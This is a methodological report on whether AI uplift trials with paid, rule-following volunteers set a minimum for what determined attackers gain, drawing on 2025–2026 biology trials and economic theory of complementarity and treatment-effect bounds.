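# Do AI uplift trials with cooperative participants set a minimum for what attackers gain?

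## What an uplift trial measures and why its result is read as a minimum

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give an AI model to one group and withhold it from another, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. In research on AI misuse, the task stands in for something dangerous, such as planning a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and volunteers stand in for the attackers. The volunteers consent to take part, are paid for their time, follow the rules, and stop when the session ends. In this report, a cooperative trial means one with participants like these.

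AI developers report such trials in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model, and use them to help decide how strong the model's safeguards should be. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two uplift trials in biology. Two months later, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Mythos 5, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors if it ran without safeguards. Nobody can recruit such actors for a trial, so anyone who uses a trial's result has to judge how it applies to them.

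One argument is that attackers have more time and drive than paid volunteers, so AI will add at least as much for them as it did for the volunteers in the trial. This inference (the minimum reading) treats the measured uplift as a lower bound on the attackers' uplift. It seems cautious, and parts of it are sound, but whether all of it is sound depends on what the trial's number measures.

### How a trial produces its number

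Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what was then the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind chatbots) of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76, the control group, could use the internet alone. Everyone worked on the same five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and staff who did not know who had used AI scored the results.

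On one task, growing a cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The uplift on that task is the difference, 13.5 percentage points. On the trial's main outcome, a chain of three tasks, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the control group, so the uplift was negative, at −1.4 percentage points.

A person's uplift is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the score they would get with AI and Y(0) is the score they would get without it. Nobody can observe both scores, because a novice can attempt a task for the first time only once. Random assignment gets around this by giving the AI group and the control group the same mix of talent and experience on average, so the difference between their mean scores estimates the average uplift.

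That average applies to the kind of people who enrolled, under the conditions of the trial. Randomisation doesn't make it apply to attackers, who are different people working under different conditions. The estimate also has sampling error. For the main outcome, Hong and colleagues estimated the ratio of the two success rates at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So even where the result can correctly be read as a minimum, that minimum is the true average, which may be some way from the published figure.

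Uplift also depends on what the control group gets. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, cites a definition that compares AI access with "status quo tools" such as internet search. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) starts from the same principle, that the risk from AI lies in its improvement over existing resources. Those resources change over time, yet in 2025 Anthropic still measured success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared the developer's own model with another AI model, Kimi K3. Two such groups could perform equally well because both models help a great deal, so Reflection's conclusion that neither gives novices material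 uplift needs evidence beyond that comparison. A practitioner interviewed about running such trials for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) observed that the effect of AI is "always relative to something", so a minimum means little unless its baseline is stated.

Whether a trial's result can be a minimum also depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group averaged 25% on the grading rubric and the group with the model averaged 63%, an uplift of 38 points, or 2.53 times. An attacker who would have scored 50% unaided could at most double that score with AI, reaching the maximum of 100%. So 2.53 times cannot be a minimum for this attacker, though 38 points still could be.

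### Three quantities under one name

People use "uplift" to mean at least three different things. The first is a model's capability, which is what it can do by itself. Benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) measure this without a human user. The second is assisted performance, Y(1) in the formula, which is how well a person does with the model. The third is uplift in the strict sense, Y(1) − Y(0), which is how much the model added to that performance.

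Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured all three on biology problems that people solve at a computer. On one multiple-answer test about human pathogens, novices with only the internet scored 0.104, novices with AI scored 0.413, and the models alone averaged 0.411. The uplift was therefore 0.309, but novices with AI did barely better than the average model alone. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored only 0.253, while the model alone scored 0.492. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, novices with AI scored 0.278, higher than the best model alone at 0.211. Each of the three quantities is a poor predictor of the other two.

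Published definitions do not always separate uplift from assisted performance. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, "real uplift" occurs when AI raises a naive actor's skills enough to perform a complex technical task competently. This definition mentions an increase in skill, but its test is the level the person reaches with AI, which is assisted performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes further disagreements about what uplift means. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute defines uplift in terms of what bad actors could do in the real world. The paper reports that OpenAI uses the word for differences between versions of a model, although in its 2024 trial OpenAI used it for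 the difference between groups of people.

The distinction matters because a minimum for one quantity need not be a minimum for the others. Suppose a trial finds a 20% success rate without AI and 50% with it (these figures are invented), and consider two attackers who are both more persistent than any of the volunteers.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
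| Attacker A | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Attacker B | 30% | 75% | 45 points |

Both attackers do better with AI than the participants did, so 50% is a minimum for assisted performance. The 30-point uplift is a valid minimum for attacker B, but it is three times attacker A's uplift, because attacker A would have achieved most of the result through persistence without AI. The trial can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because no participant was as persistent as attacker A. Attacker A's small uplift means that taking the AI away would not change much, not that the attacker is less dangerous.

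### The argument in steps

Written out, the minimum reading runs as follows.

1. Attackers have more time than trial participants, more motivation, more practice with AI and more money.
2. Each of these advantages raises the performance that a person reaches with AI.
3. Therefore each of them raises uplift, and the uplift in a cooperative trial is a lower bound on the attackers' uplift.

Step 3 is the disputed step. It follows only if each advantage improves performance with AI at least as much as performance without it. Time, motivation and money may not meet this condition, because they also help someone who has no AI. Practice with AI is different because it doesn't help someone working without AI.

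Interviews by Paskov and colleagues bear on premise 1. In mid-2025 they spoke to 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them. The interviewees discussed 16 studies between them, seven of which dealt at least in part with worst-case misuse. Researchers studying malicious or highly capable actors have to use students, professionals or domain experts instead, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries. Paskov and colleagues say the uplift estimate then depends on how well the design, incentives and task framing approximate the behaviour that matters, but they do not say that the estimate comes out too low. Their sample also has a gap on system cards, since only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

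Premise 1 seems fair as a generalisation about the attackers people worry about most. It is not true of every attacker, since some may be hurried, poor or new to AI.

Premise 2 has some direct support as it applies to AI skill. The interviewee from the AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to generative AI would show little uplift because they wouldn't know how to use the tool, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Hong and colleagues found plenty of room for such learning, since 40% of their AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Yet neither the volume of text participants exchanged with the models per session nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. This is weak evidence against the premise, because heavy use was not randomly assigned and people in difficulty may have asked for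 more help, but it is a reason not to assume that more time with a chatbot always helps.

### What researchers have and have not claimed

Explicit statements of the minimum reading are hard to find. Several authors come near it and stop short, usually at a claim about performance.

OpenAI limited its sessions to five hours and listed this among the study's limitations, noting that such limits are unlikely to bind malicious actors and suggesting that future trials might allow more time. It qualified this concern by reporting that only 2 of the 100 participants failed to finish in time and that the median participant needed a little over three hours. OpenAI did not predict that longer sessions would show a larger difference between the groups.

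Hong and colleagues wrote that their trial may underestimate what more proficient novices "could achieve", and warned against using it as an estimate of worst-case risk. What novices could achieve with AI is their assisted performance rather than their uplift. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees was also talking about assisted performance when they distinguished how well people use AI for a task now from how well they would perform after some years of getting better at it. Performance could be much higher by then, whether the uplift was larger or smaller.

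Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, wrote in February 2026 that it is not yet known whether such trials over- or underestimate real-world effects. His post was for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He took seriously the worry that a trial might understate a model's capabilities, because it measures the model's maximum ability in combination with the participants' skill at using it. Participants may be slow to learn, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make the model more useful. But he left open whether trials understate real-world effects, which is hard to reconcile with treating any trial result as a minimum.

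Anthropic was similarly cautious in the system card for Claude Opus 4, saying that it was not sure how uplift on an evaluation translates into real-world uplift and that its best estimates rested on a probabilistic model. It described text-based trials as much weaker proxies for real scenarios, which also involve hands-on know-how, access to materials and the persistence of the actor. It still kept a similar threshold for concern "to be conservative", which meant treating a written plan almost as seriously as real-world success. Anthropic did not argue that a persistent actor would gain more from the model than a participant did.

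None of these papers states that its uplift figure is a minimum for what attackers gain. That reading is mostly implied, because readers see the figure followed by a sentence about attackers having more time than the participants, and connect the two.

The phrase "lower bound" appears in discussions of AI models that work alone. An unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 2*, applies it to tests of the model's research ability by METR and Epoch AI, because the testers had very little time. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, from September 2026, raises a related concern about a biological design task ("CB" stands for chemical and biological). It estimates that Anthropic gave human participants two to ten times the resources it gave the model, and says the model's score is probably too low as a result. This reasoning is sound for capability,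 because a model that succeeds with limited resources can do the task, and more resources would not change that. But uplift is measured against a control group, which could also have used the extra time, so more time would not necessarily increase the uplift.

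## When the minimum reading is valid: how AI help interacts with effort

Extra time raises uplift only if it helps the AI group more than the control group. If another month raised the AI group's success rate by more than the control group's, the shorter trial's uplift figure would be a valid minimum for people who have that month. If the control group gained more, the figure would be too high for those people.

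### The condition in symbols

Effort here means the hours, persistence and self-teaching that a person puts into a task. Write p(e, a) for the chance of success after effort e, where a = 1 for someone who has AI and a = 0 for someone who doesn't. Uplift at effort e is then

U(e) = p(e, 1) − p(e, 0)

A trial estimates U at its participants' level of effort. This estimate is a minimum for a more determined attacker only if U is at least as large at the attacker's level. Nobody has measured U there, so we need a reason to believe this condition holds. It would be enough if U never fell as effort rose.

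Economists call this property increasing differences. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, use it alongside supermodularity, which they describe as the mathematical form of complementary inputs (inputs that make each other more productive). The two properties are equivalent for two inputs that each run from less to more, such as effort and AI access. They also give a theorem of Topkis that a smooth function f is supermodular exactly when ∂²f/∂x∂y is never negative for any two different inputs x and y. AI access is either on or off, so the test here is whether the curve p(e, 1) is at least as steep as p(e, 0) at every level of effort.

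That is a stronger requirement than it may sound. AI could raise everybody's chance of success, and effort could raise everybody's chance of success, and uplift could still fall as effort rises. Twinam (2014), in *Complementarity and Identification*, writes out the simplest case as

y = α + βt₁ + δt₂ + γt₁t₂

Uplift, the gain from AI access (t₂), equals δ + γt₁, where t₁ is effort and γ is how much uplift changes with each unit of effort. If γ is positive, effort and AI are complements, and a trial's uplift is a minimum for anyone who works harder than its participants. If γ is negative, they are substitutes, and the trial's uplift is a maximum for those people. Knowing that effort helps (β) and that AI helps (δ) is not enough to determine the sign of γ.

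The sign of the interaction can differ between groups. Twinam cites a study by Neumark and Wascher of two American policies, the minimum wage and a tax credit for low earners. A higher minimum wage strengthened the credit's effect on how much single mothers worked and did the opposite for people without children. AI and effort might likewise be complements for a trained biologist and substitutes for a beginner, or the reverse.

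### Help that is worth a fixed number of hours

An invented example shows how much can go wrong even when the AI's contribution is simple. Suppose the chance of completing a task without AI follows an S-shaped logistic curve. After h hours of work, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (h − 200)/40, so a person who works for 200 hours has an even chance. Suppose AI saves 30 hours of work, such as finding and summarising background reading. Someone who has worked for h hours with AI then has the same chance of success as someone who has worked for h + 30 hours without it.

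| Hours worked | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift (points) | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of odds | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 1.6 | 2.08 | 2.12 | 30 |
| 200 | 50.0% | 67.9% | 18 | 1.36 | 2.12 | 30 |
| 300 | 92.4% | 96.3% | 3.9 | 1.04 | 2.12 | 30 |
| 400 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 0.35 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 30 |

The AI gives everyone in the table the same help, equivalent to 30 more hours of work. At 32 hours of effort, this barely changes the success rate because people are still far from finishing (a floor effect). At 400 hours, it barely changes the rate because nearly everyone succeeds anyway (a ceiling effect). In between, the extra 30 hours can determine whether someone succeeds.

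Suppose an attacker works for 300 hours and gains 3.9 points from AI. With the same task and AI, a trial whose participants worked for 32 hours would measure an uplift of 1.6 points, which is less than this attacker gains. A trial whose participants worked for 200 hours would measure 18 points, more than four times what the attacker gains.

Uplift in this example peaks at 18.5 points for people who work 185 hours and falls symmetrically on either side. The 32-hour trial therefore gives a valid minimum for attackers who work up to 338 hours, but not for those who work longer. A trial of 185 hours or more gives no valid minimum for attackers who work longer than its participants. Longer trials are more realistic and leave a smaller gap between participants and attackers, but they can also move participants to the part of the curve where the minimum reading fails.

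When AI help is equivalent to a fixed number of extra hours of work, uplift grows with effort while returns to effort are accelerating, and shrinks once they are diminishing. Accelerating returns seem plausible at the start of a task with several linked steps, because a person can work for weeks before any attempt gets through all of them. The main outcome in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial required completing a series of linked steps, and both groups' success rates were close to zero. That result is equally compatible with AI help that would matter a great deal to more persistent people and with no help at all, so it leaves attackers' uplift uncertain and gives no evidence that the uplift is large.

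In the extreme case of substitution, the AI does the whole task and the person only passes on its output. Success with AI then stays flat however hard the person works, while unaided success rises with effort, so more effort can only reduce uplift. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the AI alone as well as people with and without it, partly to find cases where the person just relays the model's answer. On Zhang and colleagues' human-pathogen questions, novices with AI scored almost the same as models alone, which is consistent with relaying but doesn't prove it. If the novices were relaying answers, more effort would have narrowed the gap between those with and without AI mainly by raising the scores of those without it.

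### Help that makes every hour count for more

AI can also complement effort. A tool that explains why an attempt failed makes the next attempt more productive, and someone who makes fifty attempts benefits more often than someone who makes two. In the same invented task, suppose each hour worked with AI is worth 1.25 unaided hours, so the log-odds with AI are (1.25h − 200)/40.

The time saving now grows with effort. A person who would have worked 200 hours without AI gets equally far in 160 hours with it, and a person who would have worked 400 hours needs only 320. Success uplift, however, rises and then falls. It is 0.3 points at 32 hours, 28 points at 200, 6.3 points at 300 and 0.6 points at 400. A 32-hour trial would understate the uplift of a 300-hour attacker by a factor of about twenty, an error the minimum reading allows for. But a 200-hour trial would overstate it more than fourfold,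 as with substitution, because no one's chance of success can exceed 100%.

The minimum reading is best supported when AI makes effort more productive and the task is so hard that even a determined attacker would probably fail without AI. The task has to be hard because the added benefit of combining AI with effort must also appear in the outcome the trial scores, and it won't when scores are near their ceiling.

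AI plausibly complements skill, and a persistent attacker has time to acquire skill. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the laboratory trial, argues that experts will draw on a better model's abilities before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can judge the answers. On this view, expert uplift is an early sign of novice uplift. The argument is persuasive about how well experts would perform with AI but less clear about uplift, since experts also know much more than novices without AI. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) calls for researchers to begin piloting new study designs for measuring expert uplift now, which would test the argument directly.

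A ceiling on success rates can affect which policies make sense. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) proposed a "gold standard" trial in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a laboratory like one in a garage and perhaps three months, with a large payment for success. A commenter on the LessWrong copy asked what it would mean if both groups had high success rates. The reply was that this would be bad, but that AI would then be "not counterfactual", so adding safeguards to models would probably not be the way to reduce the risk.

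The reply is right about success among people with that much money, time and equipment. Both terms in U would be near 100%, so taking the AI away would change little. It applies less to people with fewer resources, because the trial itself would have supplied the money and the laboratory. The result also wouldn't show that the AI had done nothing, since in the invented example help that saves 80 hours adds only 0.6 percentage points to the success rate.

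Another commenter on the same post thought that attackers' lack of basic laboratory skill was a very weak defence, because many people have such skills and could teach them. If so, human teaching can substitute for AI coaching, and a trial whose control group has no teacher would overstate the uplift for an attacker who can find one.

### The unit can change the answer

In the table for the fixed 30-hour saving, uplift in percentage points rises and then falls with effort. The ratio of success rates falls throughout, from 2.08 to almost exactly 1, while the ratio of odds and the hours saved stay constant. The 32-hour trial therefore sets a minimum for the 300-hour attacker's uplift in percentage points, but not for the ratio of success rates. The trial's odds ratio and hours saved match the attacker's exactly.

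Milgrom and Roberts explain that this can happen because supermodularity is a cardinal concept, meaning that it depends on the numbers attached to outcomes as well as on their order. They mention a model of firms racing to patent an invention that is not supermodular when payoffs are in their original units but is when the payoffs are replaced by their logarithms. Medical statisticians call the same problem effect measure modification, a term that *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025) uses to stress that it depends on the measure chosen. *On effect-measure modification* calls it "disconcerting" that an effect can rise on one measure while it falls on another. This happens in the table between 32 and 200 hours, where uplift grows from 1.6 to 18 points as the ratio drops from 2.08 to 1.36.

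Vaccaro and colleagues nonetheless propose the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift, because it is easy to interpret and has no units, so researchers can compare it across tasks. If the success rate without AI is zero, the ratio is infinite. They treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest scrutiny, since the AI has turned someone who couldn't do the task into a possible threat.

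Such a flag needs care in a short trial, because people who can't do a task in 32 hours may still be able to do it in 300. A control group can also record no successes by chance. With a true unaided success rate of 1.5%, this would happen to a group of 76 people about one time in three. If anyone in the AI group then succeeded, the published ratio would be infinite, although the true ratio in the example is about 2.

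Percentage points are the most useful unit for estimating extra successes among people who would attempt an attack with or without AI, because the expected number is the number of attempts multiplied by U. Hours saved matter for other questions, including whether AI draws in new entrants, people who attempt an attack only because it now takes less effort. Neither question can be answered from a ratio without the unaided success rate.

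### When AI changes how hard people work

The examples so far have held effort fixed and compared results with and without AI. In a real trial, people decide how hard to work, and having AI may affect that decision. *Selective Trials* (Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, 2012) analyses this problem for randomised trials in general. A trial can correctly measure the combined effect of a treatment and people's response to it. But because researchers don't observe how much effort participants make, the result may not apply to people who would respond differently.

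Suppose a participant would put in effort e₀ without AI and e₁ with it. The trial then measures

p(e₁, 1) − p(e₀, 0) = [p(e₀, 1) − p(e₀, 0)] + [p(e₁, 1) − p(e₀, 1)]

The first bracket is what the AI adds when effort stays the same. The second is the effect of working more or less because the AI is available. An attacker whose effort is already fixed gains nothing from the second bracket.

AI may keep a bored participant going. In the invented task with the fixed 30-hour saving, suppose people without AI get discouraged and stop after 120 hours, when their chance of success is 12%. People with AI find the work less frustrating and continue to 200 hours, when their chance is 68%. The measured uplift is 56 points. AI would have added only 10 points if people using it had also stopped at 120 hours, and the other 46 come from the additional 80 hours. An attacker who would have worked 200 hours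 regardless gains 18 points, less than a third of the measured uplift.

AI may also let people coast. If the control group works for 200 hours and the AI group stops at 170, both have a 50% chance of success and the trial shows no uplift, because the participants used all of the AI's help to save time. An attacker who keeps going to 200 hours still gains the 18 points. Boredom and coasting bias the estimate in opposite directions, and readers can't tell from the success rate alone which has occurred. Trials in education, training and farming offer more direct evidence of how people adjust their effort.

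Fixed sessions limit how long participants work but not how hard they concentrate. Participants also know whether they have AI, so their results may partly reflect what they expect it to do for them, according to Paskov and colleagues. Someone who expects the chatbot to do the job may try less hard, and someone in the control group may decide early that the task is hopeless.

Pay is the usual remedy for low effort. McCaslin and colleagues say that incentives may dramatically affect performance, and that payment should aim to bring participants' motivation close to that of the highly motivated, persistent people in many threat models. Where this works, it improves the trial by bringing participants' effort closer to the attacker's. But McCaslin and colleagues also warn that bonuses can tempt people to break the rules, for example by using commercial AI tools after hours, which would reduce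 the measured uplift if members of the control group did it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* adds that payment could attract people who are there for the money and therefore approach the experiment differently. Even a well-designed bonus motivates a few weeks of hard work, which may not resemble years of commitment to a cause.

### What weaker assumptions can establish

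Increasing differences may be too strong an assumption, but weaker ones still support some conclusions. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) describes two. Monotone treatment response, which Manski introduced in 1997, is the assumption that more of a treatment never makes any individual's outcome worse. Monotone treatment selection, which Manski and Pepper introduced in 2000, is the assumption that people who get more of a treatment would do at least as well on average as other people if both groups got the same amount, whatever that amount was.

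In the invented trial, 20% of participants succeeded without AI and 50% with it. If an attacker differs from them only in working harder, and more effort never lowers the chance of success, the attacker succeeds with AI at least 50% of the time. The table shows that the bounds on uplift are much looser.

| What one assumes | Attacker's uplift lies between |
|---|---|
| More effort never lowers success | −50 and 80 points |
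| The same, and AI never lowers success | 0 and 80 points |
| Both, and uplift never falls as effort rises | 30 and 80 points |
| Both, and uplift never rises as effort rises | 0 and 30 points |

Under the two assumptions that most people would accept, the attacker's guaranteed minimum gain from AI is zero. Raising that minimum to the trial's 30 points requires assuming increasing differences, and under the opposite assumption 30 points is the maximum. The attacker's chance of success with AI is at least 50% in every row. Twinam proves a parallel result for data on two treatments that are each present or absent. Supermodularity narrows the bounds on some treatment effects but not on average outcomes.

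An estimate of the attacker's chance of success without AI (q) can give a positive minimum for uplift. The attacker's success rate with AI is at least 50%, so uplift is at least 50 − q points. AI must add at least 20 points for attacker B, who would succeed 30% of the time unaided, but the minimum is zero for attacker A, who would succeed 60% of the time. The minimum is never larger than the uplift measured in the trial, and it falls to zero once the attacker can do unaided what the participants did with AI. The most valuable missing number is therefore the unaided success rate of determined people. METR counts a baseline for novice ability among the laboratory trial's achievements and notes that people had disagreed sharply about it before. No trial of novices can supply the same baseline for people who persist for far longer.

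Diminishing returns would limit q. If each hour of unaided work adds no more than the hour before, doubling the effort can at most double the success rate. An attacker who works twice as long as the participants therefore succeeds unaided at most 40% of the time, and gains at least 10 points from AI. At two and a half times the effort, the guaranteed gain falls to zero. *Concave-Monotone Treatment Response and Monotone Treatment Selection* (Okumura and Usui) applies a similar assumption to the wage returns to schooling, and its upper estimates are substantially smaller than those from weaker assumptions. For hard technical tasks, though, it is doubtful that returns diminish from the first hour. On the logistic curve, going from 32 hours to 200 multiplies the unaided success rate by more than thirty.

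The argument so far treats the attacker as a participant who works harder. Manski and Pepper distinguish two meanings of a statement such as "success rises with effort". It may mean that a given person would do better by working more, or that people who work more tend to do better, perhaps because they are more able to begin with. Carrying a bound from participants to attackers requires the first claim and the assumption that attackers are at least as able as participants at equal effort. That assumption could fail if a trial recruited graduate students and the attackers had little education.

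Such bounds can be informative when the data are rich. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper found that one of their assumptions had little power by itself, but adding monotone response and monotone selection gave fairly tight bounds. They had wages for people with many different amounts of schooling, whereas an uplift trial usually has one time limit and one pay scheme. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to treat a single study as informative about one specific configuration.

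A better trial could test whether uplift grows with effort instead of assuming it. Researchers would randomise effort as well as AI access, for instance by giving some people in each group twice as long or a much larger bonus. Twinam points out that randomised trials with several treatments can establish whether average effects are supermodular (each treatment increases the other's effect) or submodular (each reduces it). A trial's result would hold only for the range of effort tested. Such trials also need many more participants, because they must estimate how much uplift differs between effort levels, and each uplift is itself a difference between groups.

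### Differences that matter at any level of effort

Secrecy and model safeguards can lower an attacker's uplift however hard the attacker works. Participants in the laboratory trial had nothing to hide and used models with the safety classifiers off. An attacker using a public model may meet refusals, or may have to disguise a question so heavily that the answer is little use. If safeguards blocked the relevant help completely, p(e, 1) would equal p(e, 0) and uplift would be zero, whatever a trial had found. Safeguards can also change during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that, while planning a cybersecurity study, the team began to see many more refusals from what was nominally the same model. Secrecy can also raise uplift, because an attacker who can't consult colleagues may depend more on a chatbot and would do worse without one. A trial run with safeguards off can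 at best set a minimum for attackers who can get the same help from the model.

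## Biology trials: time limits, pay and what the control group could do

The results of two biology trials published in 2026 seem to conflict. In Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely than the control group to complete the main chain of tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices solved biology problems at a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Before applying either result to a determined attacker, we need to know how long the participants worked, what they earned and what help the control group could get, because these all affect how well people do with and without AI.

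### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, the research nonprofit behind the laboratory trial, gave each participant 156 hours in an equipped laboratory. Most participants (81%) were undergraduates. All participants received a list of objectives with no instructions for reaching them, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the organisers blocked email, messaging and chatrooms so nobody could ask another person for help. The rules also forbade studying for the tasks between sessions. Participants earned an hourly wage plus a bonus "upon completion of the protocol", which may have meant staying until the end rather than succeeding at the tasks.

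The table compares these conditions with those a determined attacker would have. "Too high" means the trial would overstate the attacker's uplift, and "too low" means it would understate it.

| Condition in the trial | A determined attacker | Likely error in the trial's uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 156 hours over eight weeks | Has months or years | Too low if participants were far from succeeding, too high if they were close |
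| No study between sessions | Can study every evening | Too high if AI replaces study, too low if it makes study more productive |
| Hourly pay and a bonus | Wants the result itself | Depends on how pay affected effort in each group |
| No questions to other people | May know someone to ask | Too high if that person could do the AI's job |
| Laboratory and materials supplied | Has to obtain them | Too low if AI helps to obtain them, too high if lacking them would stop the attacker anyway |
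| Safety classifiers off | May meet refusals | Too high |
| Four hours of AI training, mid-2025 models | Has months of practice and newer models | Too low |

Without a further assumption, only the last row supports treating the trial results as a minimum, and it concerns the quality of the AI and people's skill with it, not their effort. The row on refusals suggests that attackers would gain less than the participants did. In most of the other rows, whether attackers would gain more or less depends on whether AI replaces what they have and the participants lacked.

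Pay seems to have kept people coming, since they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. How hard they worked is less certain. On a standard workload questionnaire, both groups rated their effort at 5.7 on average in the first week. By the eighth week, the average was 5.4 in the control group and 5.1 in the AI group, a small difference given how much individual ratings varied. So there is little sign that people with AI slacked off or that people without it became discouraged, and the trial's uplift probably reflects what AI added at similar levels of effort. But both groups may still have been far less motivated than an attacker would be.

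### Was the control group catching up?

If AI mainly replaces effort, a control group with enough time should catch up. Cell culture is the best test of this because it is the only long task that many people in both groups completed. Half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31, and half of the control group by about day 45. The control group was still adding successes in the last week or so, but it finished well behind, with 55.3% succeeding compared with 68.8% of the AI group.

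Hong and colleagues estimate that people with AI succeeded six days sooner on average, counting anyone who never succeeded as having taken the full 53 days of observation. This figure equals the area between the two groups' completion curves, so dividing it by 53 gives an average gap of about 11 percentage points over the whole trial. Nobody could finish in the first days, so the gap must have averaged more than 11 points once people began to succeed. It ended at 13.5 points. A gap that opened in the early weeks and then stayed roughly level would fit both numbers, though the comparison is approximate because the curves treat dropouts a little differently from the final percentages. There is no clear sign that the control group was catching up or falling further behind within eight weeks.

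Results beyond eight weeks can only be extrapolated. In the logistic example from the previous section, uplift peaks when the two groups' success rates add up to 100%, and for cell culture they add up to 124%. If cell culture followed that pattern, more effort would shrink the gap between the groups, and 13.5 points would overestimate the uplift for someone who kept going for months. The pattern may not hold, because some participants might never have succeeded without AI, however long they tried.

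The six-day figure mixes people who succeeded sooner with people who succeeded only because they had AI, so it isn't a pure time saving either. An attacker who would eventually succeed without AI gains only time. The median number of attempts needed to succeed was three with AI and four without it, which suggests that such an attacker would save some time, but not much.

The trial gives weak evidence that uplift grows with effort when effort is low. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 sessions, and their success rates in cell culture were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, an uplift of 17.2 points. Among the other 25, who gave up early, two people in each group succeeded, so AI made no visible difference. The evidence is weak because participants decided for themselves whether to keep coming, and AI may have affected who stayed.

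Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because people who complete a late step have usually completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries through. Part of the lead arose because more people in the AI group started the tasks. A determined attacker would start anyway and so gains nothing from this part of the effect, but it could matter a good deal for new entrants.

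Substitution might also show up as a smaller benefit for better-prepared participants. For cell culture, the odds ratio between the AI group and the control group was multiplied by an estimated 0.68 for each standard deviation of prior biology experience (95% interval 0.34 to 1.36). For prior experience with AI, the factor was 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16). Both estimates suggest that AI helped better-prepared participants less, but both intervals include 1 (no difference), so I would not rely much on either. The result for AI experience is also odd, because such experience should help only the group that had AI.

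### Noise, and a null result at the floor

The argument about attackers assumes that we know the participants' own uplift. For the laboratory trial we know it only roughly.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | 95% interval for uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −14.9 to 9.2 |
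| Virus production (a harmless virus) | 18.2% | 11.8% | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | −5.6 to 13.4 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −9.9 to 6.9 |

A published uplift figure is not a lower bound, even for people exactly like the participants, because an unbiased estimate falls above the true value about as often as below it. A cautious minimum would be the lower end of the interval, and every interval in the table extends below zero. For cell culture, that minimum would be −1.8 points, not the estimate of 13.5. Choosing cell culture because it shows the largest effect also makes an overestimate more likely, since the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

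After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues reduced the noise by fitting one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but the interval also includes the possibility that AI makes people somewhat less successful.

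The trial found less uplift than almost everyone expected. The Forecasting Research Institute published predictions that forecasters made before the results were known, along with how they changed their minds afterwards. They expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks, an uplift of 15 percentage points. The trial's designers had planned for an even larger effect, with rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Five people in the control group and four in the AI group completed all three tasks. With two more successes, the AI group would have done better than the control group.

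Such low numbers left the trial with little power. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, the upper end of the interval for all three core tasks is 6.9 points, well below the 15 points that forecasters expected, so the forecasters were wrong about these participants using these models in these conditions.

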